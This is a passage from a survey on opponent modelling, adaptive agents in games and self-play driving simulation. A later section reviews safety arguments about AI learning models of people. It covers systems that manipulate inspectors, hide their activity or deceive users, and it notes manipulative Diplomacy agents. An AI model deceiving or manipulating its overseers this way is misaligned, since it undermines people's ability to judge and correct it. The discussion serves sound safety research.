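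For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent might have three weights, one per throw, and choose each throw with probability proportional to e raised to its weight. All three weights start at zero, and the opponent throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. With α = 12, one exact gradient step changes the weights for rock, paper and scissors to 0, 1 and −1, so the agent throws paper 67% of the time and wins an average of 0.14 points per round, out of a possible 0.25. A good starting point gives several throws a substantial probability, because the gradient for each throw shrinks with its current probability. An agent that started out throwing rock 98% of the time would barely change after the same step.

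Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, 2017) developed a method for training agents to adapt during play and tested it against other programs in RoboSumo, a simulated sumo contest. With only a little experience of a new situation, their agents adapted much more efficiently than agents that merely reacted. In a population of agents that learned and competed, the ones trained to adapt seemed to do best.

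In the memory-based form, the weights stay fixed during play. A recurrent network or a transformer takes in the history of the series, and its behaviour changes as the history grows, which is called in-context adaptation. During training, the network learns a rule for updating beliefs by playing many series against many opponents, so nobody has to program one. Most of the recent experiments use this form, partly because an agent can adapt after a single move without estimating a gradient from noisy results.

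### A guess about the opponent

A calculation by hand shows what such a network has to learn. Suppose an agent knows that its opponent is one of two types, and considers them equally likely:

| Type | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-lover | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Scissors-lover | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

Before the first round, the agent assigns a probability of ⅜ to the opponent playing rock, ⅜ to scissors and ¼ to paper. Its best reply is rock, which earns ⅜ − ¼ = ⅛ of a point on average.

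The opponent then throws rock, rock and paper. A rock-lover does this with probability ½ × ½ × ¼ = 1/16, and a scissors-lover with probability ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/64. These throws are four times as likely from a rock-lover, so the agent raises its probability for that type to 80%. It expects rock 45% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 30%. Its best reply is now paper, which earns 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 points on average.

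Now suppose the opponent is a paper-lover, a type the agent has never considered. Both types it knows throw paper a quarter of the time, so seeing paper never changes its belief. The belief shifts back and forth with small differences between the numbers of rocks and scissors, so the agent switches between rock and paper. It never throws scissors, which would win an average of a quarter of a point per round. More rounds don't help, and in the long run the agent loses about an eighth of a point per round, worse than the even mixture.

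An opponent that adapts to the agent can do much more damage. It knows its own throws, so if it also knows the agent's rule, it can work out the agent's beliefs and next throw. If the agent always plays its best reply and breaks ties in a fixed way, this opponent can win every round.

### Exploiting a guess without risking too much

The agent can limit its losses by mixing its best reply b with an equilibrium strategy π*:

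π = λπ* + (1 − λ)b.

Here λ is the probability of playing safe. After the three throws above, the mixture has these results:

| λ | Expected gain if the belief is sound | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 1 |

Both columns grow in proportion to 1 − λ, so the formula doesn't determine which λ the agent should choose. The choice depends on how reliable the agent's list of possible opponents is. In other two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the mixture is at most (1 − λ) times that of the best reply.

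In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer to make this trade-off in Leduc poker, a game small enough to calculate equilibria and best responses exactly. They created opponents by taking an equilibrium strategy and biasing its choices, for example towards raising or folding, with some random noise. They used 50 of these opponents for training and another 12 for testing. The test opponents covered six styles at two strengths and came from the same procedure with different random seeds.

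In the first phase of training, StratFormer plays close to equilibrium while learning to predict what its opponent will do. It receives running counts of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in different situations. In the second phase, it learns to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium and the best response to each training opponent, with

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40),

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand, a standard unit of stakes. The network therefore learns to play a pure best response against opponents with an exploitability of 0.40 or more, and to stay somewhat closer to equilibrium against better ones. During play it doesn't know ε and has to judge from the opponent's behaviour.

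Averaged over the 12 test opponents, StratFormer won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did on the same deals. Most of this gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against whom it was 0.821. The average gain against the other 11 was 0.041. Against a player who called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium player, and Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. Besides predicting how an opponent would play, the agent had to learn how to use that prediction.

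Caen and colleagues also describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as an equilibrium strategy, because it did only 0.05 worse than the equilibrium player when both faced an equilibrium opponent. This is weak evidence, because even a very exploitable policy can break even against an equilibrium player. Measuring StratFormer's safety would require training an attacker against it. They cite earlier work by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm on how far a player can safely depart from equilibrium, but StratFormer doesn't yet include safety guarantees, and no people played against it.

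### Recognising opponents of a familiar kind

StratFormer's designers decided what it should predict about its opponents. But in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue that the most useful prediction depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent needs to predict the opponent's next move, while in chess it also needs to consider later positions. Their system, MIX, has four small networks that learn to predict the opponent's actions, what the opponent can see, the future state of the game and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how much weight to give each prediction.

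MIX was tested against unseen opponents in Kuhn poker, a foraging game and a chase in which three predators pursue the agent. In Kuhn poker, MIX and an earlier method, LIAM, did better than the other methods against both familiar and unseen opponents. In the other two games, MIX generally matched or beat the methods it was compared with, although one did slightly better in the foraging version with the least varied opponents. Every method tended to do worse against unseen opponents than against familiar ones.

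The unseen opponents were still very similar to the training ones. In the chase and the foraging game, the same training procedure produced both sets. In Kuhn poker, the researchers set how often each opponent bluffed with the lowest card and how often it called a bet with the middle one. The possible combinations fall into six regions, each with its own winning counter-strategy, and the researchers drew one test opponent from each. The training set also had six opponents, apparently one per region. If so, the agent had already practised the right counter-strategy for every test opponent and only had to recognise when to use it.

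MIX also did best in a football game with six opponents, but only against the built-in players it had trained with. None of the tests involved people. The memory covers only one episode, but an episode of Kuhn poker contains at least 33 hands, so the agent has time to learn something about its opponent.

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single network will learn to adapt at all when its partners vary widely. They illustrate this with a signalling game that lasts 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or passes for no points. He then sees the correct answer. Each Alice has her own code.

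Bob could pass the first time he sees each signal and answer correctly after that, which would earn about 12 points whatever code Alice uses. But a single network trained with many Alices didn't learn a strategy this good. As the number of training partners grew, the network fell further behind an agent that chose among specialists. Ni and colleagues think the network learned a fixed compromise because that was easier.

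Their own method first groups the training partners by how well they work together. If A and B are two pairs of cooks that trained separately, their similarity is

s(A, B) = (mixed scores) / (own scores),

where the top adds the scores of the two mixed pairs and the bottom adds the scores of the original pairs. If each original pair earns 200 points and each mixed pair 100, the similarity is 200/400, or 0.5. The system trains one specialist agent for each group. During play, other networks infer what the new partner is trying to do, such as fetch an onion, and the system hands control to the specialist whose group seems to fit best. This kind of inference about another mind is what psychologists call theory of mind.

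Ni and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked with ten training partners and ten held-out ones. The method matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. All twenty partners came from self-play with randomly altered rewards, and no people took part. Like the rock-paper-scissors player with two hypotheses, the system always picks the closest group it has learned, even if the partner fits none of them well.

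### Partners who adapt as well

All these test opponents used fixed policies, whereas people adjust to the agent while it adjusts to them. Two adaptive cooks can each switch to the other's recipe at the same moment and remain mismatched. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Agents must therefore assume something about how their partners adapt.

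NestRL assumes that partners learn in levels:

1. Level-0 agents follow fixed policies designed by hand, each committed to one recipe.
2. Level-1 agents learn to work with various level-0 agents, so they learn to adapt.
3. The level-2 agent, which is the one meant for people, learns to work with various frozen level-1 agents.

Freezing each level stops the agents from developing private signals together. When Biswas and colleagues instead let pairs learn at the same time, the agents succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 19% of games with partners from other runs.

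One experiment used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks each choose one of three salads without talking. Each cook has to supply one ingredient, so the salad fails if they choose differently. The cooks play five episodes in a row, and the agent can use what it learned in earlier ones. Level-1 agents learned to wait for a fixed partner to reveal its choice, while the level-2 agent learned to choose first, which it did in 80% of episodes with level-1 partners.

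The researchers also retrained five other kinds of agent with level-1 partners, instead of the fixed partners these methods had used before. The table shows how often each agent succeeded with held-out level-1 partners, which were trained the same way but with new random seeds.

| Network design | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
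| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |

Each design had its own set of test partners, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But every design improved, which suggests that practice with adaptive partners mattered more than the choice of network.

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE, the strongest rival in its original form. Teams with NestRL delivered their dish in 79.6% of episodes, versus 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive.

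These results are very close to the 82% and 56% that the two agents achieved with held-out artificial partners, although NestRL used no records of human play. It is less clear whether NestRL adapted to people or they adapted to it, because NestRL had learned to choose a recipe early and people may have learned to follow it. The study also compared two agents that differed in both network and training. Including NestRL's own network trained only with fixed partners would have been more informative.

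In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) study partners that can switch between some conventions but not others. They first train agents by self-play and group them by which ones work well together. They then train adaptive partners, each with only some of the groups, so each learns a limited set of conventions. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners. It must find the best convention that its partner can follow, as in the example with habits worth 4 and 8 points.

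They tested it with three kinds of partner. Fixed partners follow one convention. Trained adaptive partners come from the same procedure as those in training, but learn from a separate set of fixed agents. Hand-coded adaptive partners follow simple rules that the researchers wrote, so they don't come from that procedure. In one game, for example, a hand-coded partner repeats the same action until the agent plays one particular alternative, then switches to that alternative for the rest of the game.

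The table gives the score as a percentage of the best possible result with each partner, in versions of the games where every convention has a different value. Fictitious Co-Play's result comes first and ConventionPlay's second:

| Game | Fixed | Trained adaptive | Hand-coded adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 95 / 86 | 39 / 81 | 49 / 51 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 87 / 97 | 75 / 91 | 63 / 78 |
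| Building an object together | 53 / 63 | 18 / 67 | 28 / 68 |

In the matching game, the agent spent three to six rounds testing whether a fixed partner would switch, while most of the others settled within three. This helps explain why it did worse with fixed partners there. Sriraman and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that any agent prepared for many partners may lose some performance this way, because it has to find out which partner it has.

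Changing the generator affected ConventionPlay's lead over Fictitious Co-Play much more in some games than in others. In the matching game, the lead fell from 42 points with trained adaptive partners to 2 with hand-coded ones, perhaps because each hand-coded partner would switch to only one of seven other actions. In the landmark game, the lead was about the same with both kinds of partner, and in the building game it fell from 49 points to 40. The building results varied a lot between training runs, and each method had only five runs. No people took part in any of these tests.

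### When adapting becomes a weakness

An agent that adapts in context still has fixed weights, so it follows one fixed rule for turning histories into actions over a whole series of games. An attacker can train against that rule, just as attackers trained against KataGo, and can also influence what the agent learns about its opponent.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

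The researchers first trained an agent against simple programs that decide whether to cooperate based only on the previous round. Each program has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent learned to identify a program within a game of 100 rounds and switch to a best response. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by rewarding its cooperation just enough to make cooperating worthwhile and keeping most of the benefit.

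For example, suppose two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets nothing. The extorter cooperates 60% of the time as long as the other player always cooperates, and defects for good once the other player defects. In a long game, the adaptive agent does best by cooperating, which earns it an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points per round, compared with 1 point for mutual defection. The extorter averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. It could not exploit a player who always defected.

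When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. Weis and colleagues found that agents also learned to cooperate if they played half their games against another learning agent and half against the random programs. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting. So did agents that received the opponent's identity at the start of each game, so having to work out who they were playing seems to have been essential for cooperation.

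The test programs came from the same five-number family as the training programs, and no people played. The frozen agent could adapt to new members of that family, but it was vulnerable to an opponent that had learned how it adapts. In a zero-sum game, two such players couldn't both gain from cooperating, so a developer couldn't expect this vulnerability to disappear in the same way.

### From new samples to new people

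If held-out opponents come from the same distribution as the training ones, a large enough test gives a good estimate of how the agent will do against other opponents from that distribution. The estimate applies to people only if they play like those opponents. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its test games, and 70% of people play like the test opponents while the other 30% play in ways that never appear in the distribution. The agent's win rate against people could then be anywhere from 63%, if it always loses to the second group, to 93%, if it always beats them. Testing it on another thousand opponents from the same distribution wouldn't narrow this range.

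Of the recent experiments with in-context adaptation above, only NestRL's included people, and its results with artificial partners predicted the human results well. The task probably made this easier, because there were only three recipes, people wanted the agent to succeed, and the artificial partners covered most of the ways a sensible person might behave. Results against StratFormer's opponents would be much less useful for predicting results against human poker players, who can change style in the middle of a match or pretend to have a weakness.

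None of the competitive agents here has faced a person, so there is no evidence yet that in-context adaptation helps against people who are trying to win. ROA-Star, the StarCraft agent that learned to infer its opponent's hidden plans, did face professionals, and they did better against it as the series went on. A useful experiment would have people play long series against two copies of the same adaptive agent, one that keeps its memory between games and one that starts each game without it. The copy with memory would do better if it were learning something useful about the people it plays, and worse if they were learning to manipulate it.

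## Does leaving out human data keep an AI from outplaying people?

Agents that had never seen a human game beat the best players at Stratego and Generals.io. These results suggest that leaving out human data won't stop an AI from beating people in a contest with fixed rules. But the researchers who proposed building AI without knowledge of people were less worried about AI winning games than about systems that learn to deceive and manipulate their users.

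### The case against modelling people

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, set out the argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean whatever a system learns about what people value, approve of or do. They want more research on powerful AI that works without such models, alongside approaches that use them.

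In the main example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city. The developers first try it on made-up cities, and its designs look good and come with persuasive arguments. Looking good is fair evidence that a design is good if the AI knows nothing about people, but if the AI has learned what people approve of, the design may only be convincing.

Suppose one design in five is good, and good designs always pass inspection. If bad designs pass 10% of the time, about 71% of the designs that pass are good. If knowledge of the inspectors raises that 10% to 60%, the share of passing designs that are good falls to about 29%.

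Leaving out human models doesn't completely remove the problem. Developers who reject bad designs, adjust the system and try again may end up with a system whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the pressure toward such mistakes to be weaker than in a system that aims directly at human approval.

They also worry that a fairly small mistake in building the system could have very bad results, because they consider modelling people "very close to human manipulation in design space". A good psychological model makes it easier for an AI to hide its activity from people or manipulate them.

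*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a more specific plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what a network is computing, to check that it isn't processing anything unrelated to those problems. Hubinger expects such a system to be much less able to trick people.

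### What the supporters concede

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that an AI system built to avoid modelling people is hard to put to good use. Describing a task such as designing a transit system reveals something about its passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever wrote them. Developers would also have to specify exactly what they want, and explicit specifications usually leave something out. For some tasks, modelling people may be the best way to perform well.

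Hubinger thinks the most capable STEM systems would probably still develop goals that conflict with ours. Restricting a model to thinking about technical subjects isn't quite enough either, because the model could build another that thinks about other things. A STEM AI also couldn't help researchers align later systems with people, since that requires thinking about people, so it could make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

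Some safety plans also have people inspect a system's reasoning during training, and a system that has to satisfy inspectors will probably learn about them. Developers who rule out human models may therefore have to give up these inspections, which could have caught deception.

### Winning, predicting and influencing

An AI that "outplays" a person might win under the game's rules, predict what the person will do, or change what the person believes or wants. An AI can have one of these abilities without having the others.

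An agent can win without predicting its opponents' moves well. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability won't lose on average to anyone, and doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. DORA, a Diplomacy agent trained from scratch, beat leading players in the two-player variant, although it predicted human orders poorly in the no-press game.

An agent can also resemble people more closely and still perform worse. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their driving policies with an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. The imitation model scored highest for realism, at 0.755, while a self-play policy anchored to half an hour of human driving scored 0.725. But among recorded traffic, the imitation model caused collisions in 1.6% of tests, compared with 0.7% for the anchored policy. When copies of the same policy drove together,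 the collision rate was 6.1% for the imitation model and 0.2% for the anchored policy.

Games offer much less evidence about influence. A Stratego agent can learn to bluff through self-play, because its opponent also draws conclusions from the agent's moves. But it only influences beliefs about hidden pieces, and only through legal moves. Persuading someone to switch off a safety check requires knowing what that person trusts and wants. The most manipulative behaviour in Diplomacy, such as Diplodocus's false offer of friendship and Cicero's convenient apologies, came from agents that learned from human data.

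The ladder results are therefore good evidence about winning and weak evidence about manipulation. They don't refute Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern.

One danger on their list, hacking into computers that people believe are secure, may not require a psychological model. They say such a model helps, and it would certainly help a system trick an employee out of a password. But finding a flaw in a program may require only knowledge of programs, which makes it more like finding a winning sequence in Go. A system confined to technical subjects could therefore be dangerous in this way without ever modelling a person.

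### How human knowledge gets in anyway

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual environments is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Self-play agents are close to the first kind, but human knowledge can still reach them by several routes:

- People make the rules and maps. Stratego's rules reward bluffing because people enjoy it, and road maps contain lanes and stop lines that people invented to avoid hitting one another.
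- Developers write rewards that reflect what they know. OpenAI Five earned rewards for gold and destroyed buildings long before it could win a game by planning.
- Tests on people, or on models of them, guide design choices. Strouse and colleagues used a model of human play to choose the size of their population of cooks.
- The system meets people after release. KataGo's developer added positions that online players had found to its training, and an agent with memory can learn about its opponent during play even if its weights are fixed.

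These routes don't all teach a system the same things, and it learns almost nothing about human psychology from a reward for gold. Contact with people after release is a more serious problem for the proposal, because a useful system has to deal with someone, and it can learn how people respond from each conversation or game.

### Learning to drive without human drivers

Self-driving cars offer a test outside board and video games. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe GIGAFLOW, Apple's simulator for training driving policies entirely by self-play. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It cost less than $8,000 at the cloud prices used in the paper.

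The developers trained the network on eight artificial maps with 136 kilometres of road, stretching, skewing and flipping the maps to create 128 versions. The same network controlled all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world. The developers varied their behaviour by giving each one its own size, handling and reward weights. The others could see its size but not its handling or reward weights.

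For example, an agent that collided at speed v, in metres per second, lost

α + 0.1v

points, where α was drawn at random between 0 and 3. At 2 metres per second, the most reckless agent lost 0.2 points and the most cautious lost 3.2. Reaching a goal earned 1 point, so a reckless driver might accept a slow bump to get there. Other weights covered comfort, lane position, reversing and red lights. Up to 5% of agents sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random.

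This gave the policy a varied population to practise with, even without a league. The variety came from people who knew that real drivers can be impatient, careless or distracted.

The developers then tested the policy, without further training, on three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | How the other vehicles behaved | Best earlier score | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Hand-written rules, plus staged hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
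| nuPlan | A rule-based driver model, starting from real traffic positions | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | A rule-based driver model, following recorded human paths | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

The Waymax benchmark has no combined score, so the developers devised one. In Waymax, they also used the place each recorded human driver had reached as one of the policy's goals, so testing involved a little human data.

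### Whether the traffic reacted

The paper says that the policy drove "amidst human drivers", but no person reacted to it in any of these tests. The vehicles in nuPlan and Waymax did react, using versions of a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. In nuPlan, a vehicle's acceleration is

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where a is its maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed it wants, s the distance to whatever is ahead and s* the distance it considers safe. Take a vehicle that is moving at 10 metres per second, wants to reach 15 and considers 10 metres safe. With 20 metres of clear road it accelerates at 0.55a. With only 10 metres, it slows down at 0.2a.

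A driver like this can avoid hitting the car in front, but it can't wave someone through, take offence or guess that a hesitant driver is lost. The pedestrians in nuPlan replayed recorded movements, so they didn't react at all.

The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that only five, all in Waymax, were avoidable and the policy's fault. They attribute most of the others to scenarios that began with a collision or to the behaviour of the simulated traffic. One of the five happened while the policy was trying to avoid a vehicle that was about to hit it from behind. These are the developers' own judgements, though they published videos of the collisions.

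The policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents when it drove among copies of itself, all set to drive cautiously. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The policy's result shows that the copies fit in with one another very well. Two incompatible runs of DORA would also have fit in well with their own copies if each had played only itself.

A separate test measured how closely the policy reproduced recorded human behaviour. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, better than several methods trained on human driving. The best imitation method scored 0.66, and the recordings themselves scored 0.72. Leaving every road user motionless scored 0.50, so even a poor imitation scores fairly high. GIGAFLOW did well at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but much less well at matching human speeds. It seems to have learned the parts of human driving that serve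 the goal of arriving safely, but fewer of people's other driving habits.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and gave the policy positions and speeds directly rather than camera images.

Later results are mixed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with different software. The resulting policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's, but the researchers had also made major changes to the training. *TerraZero* (2026) calls GIGAFLOW the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving but criticises its reliance on artificial maps.

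It is also unclear how much self-play contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled only its own car with a self-play version that also controlled up to ten surrounding vehicles. The self-play version trained for twice as many updates, but average results across six tests were similar. Varied traffic may matter more than having the other drivers improve along with the policy.

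### What exclusion can and can't prevent

The argument that leaving out human data achieves little is strongest where the rules define the goal and simulation takes little computation. An agent can then generate its own experience, and human games mainly save time. AlphaStar did badly without human replays, but the test was short, and more computation or a series of easier tasks might have helped. Leaving out human data in such a domain would slow training but would not clearly limit how strong the system could become.

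Leaving out human data matters more where success depends on choices that people could have made differently. Self-play can't discover that English speakers say "sorry", or which side of the road a country drives on, because the rules of the game don't determine either. An agent that practises persuasion only on copies of itself learns what persuades those copies. DORA's mediocre score among six people shows how much this ignorance can hurt a player that needs allies. *SPACeR* (2025) lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. An agent that drives poorly among people because it doesn't know how they behave would also be poor at manipulating them.

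Even a little human data may remove that protection. In driving experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, half an hour of human records, 0.04% of the available training set, pulled a policy with about 60 years of simulated practice towards human habits. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's view that developers should model people either very well or not at all, because a system given a few human records may already have learned a good deal about how people behave.

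Learning to persuade people would probably take far more data than learning to drive, because most of what people do when driving depends on the road and the traffic. But nobody has measured how much human data a capable system trained without any would need before it could manipulate people, or how many conversations after release would be enough.
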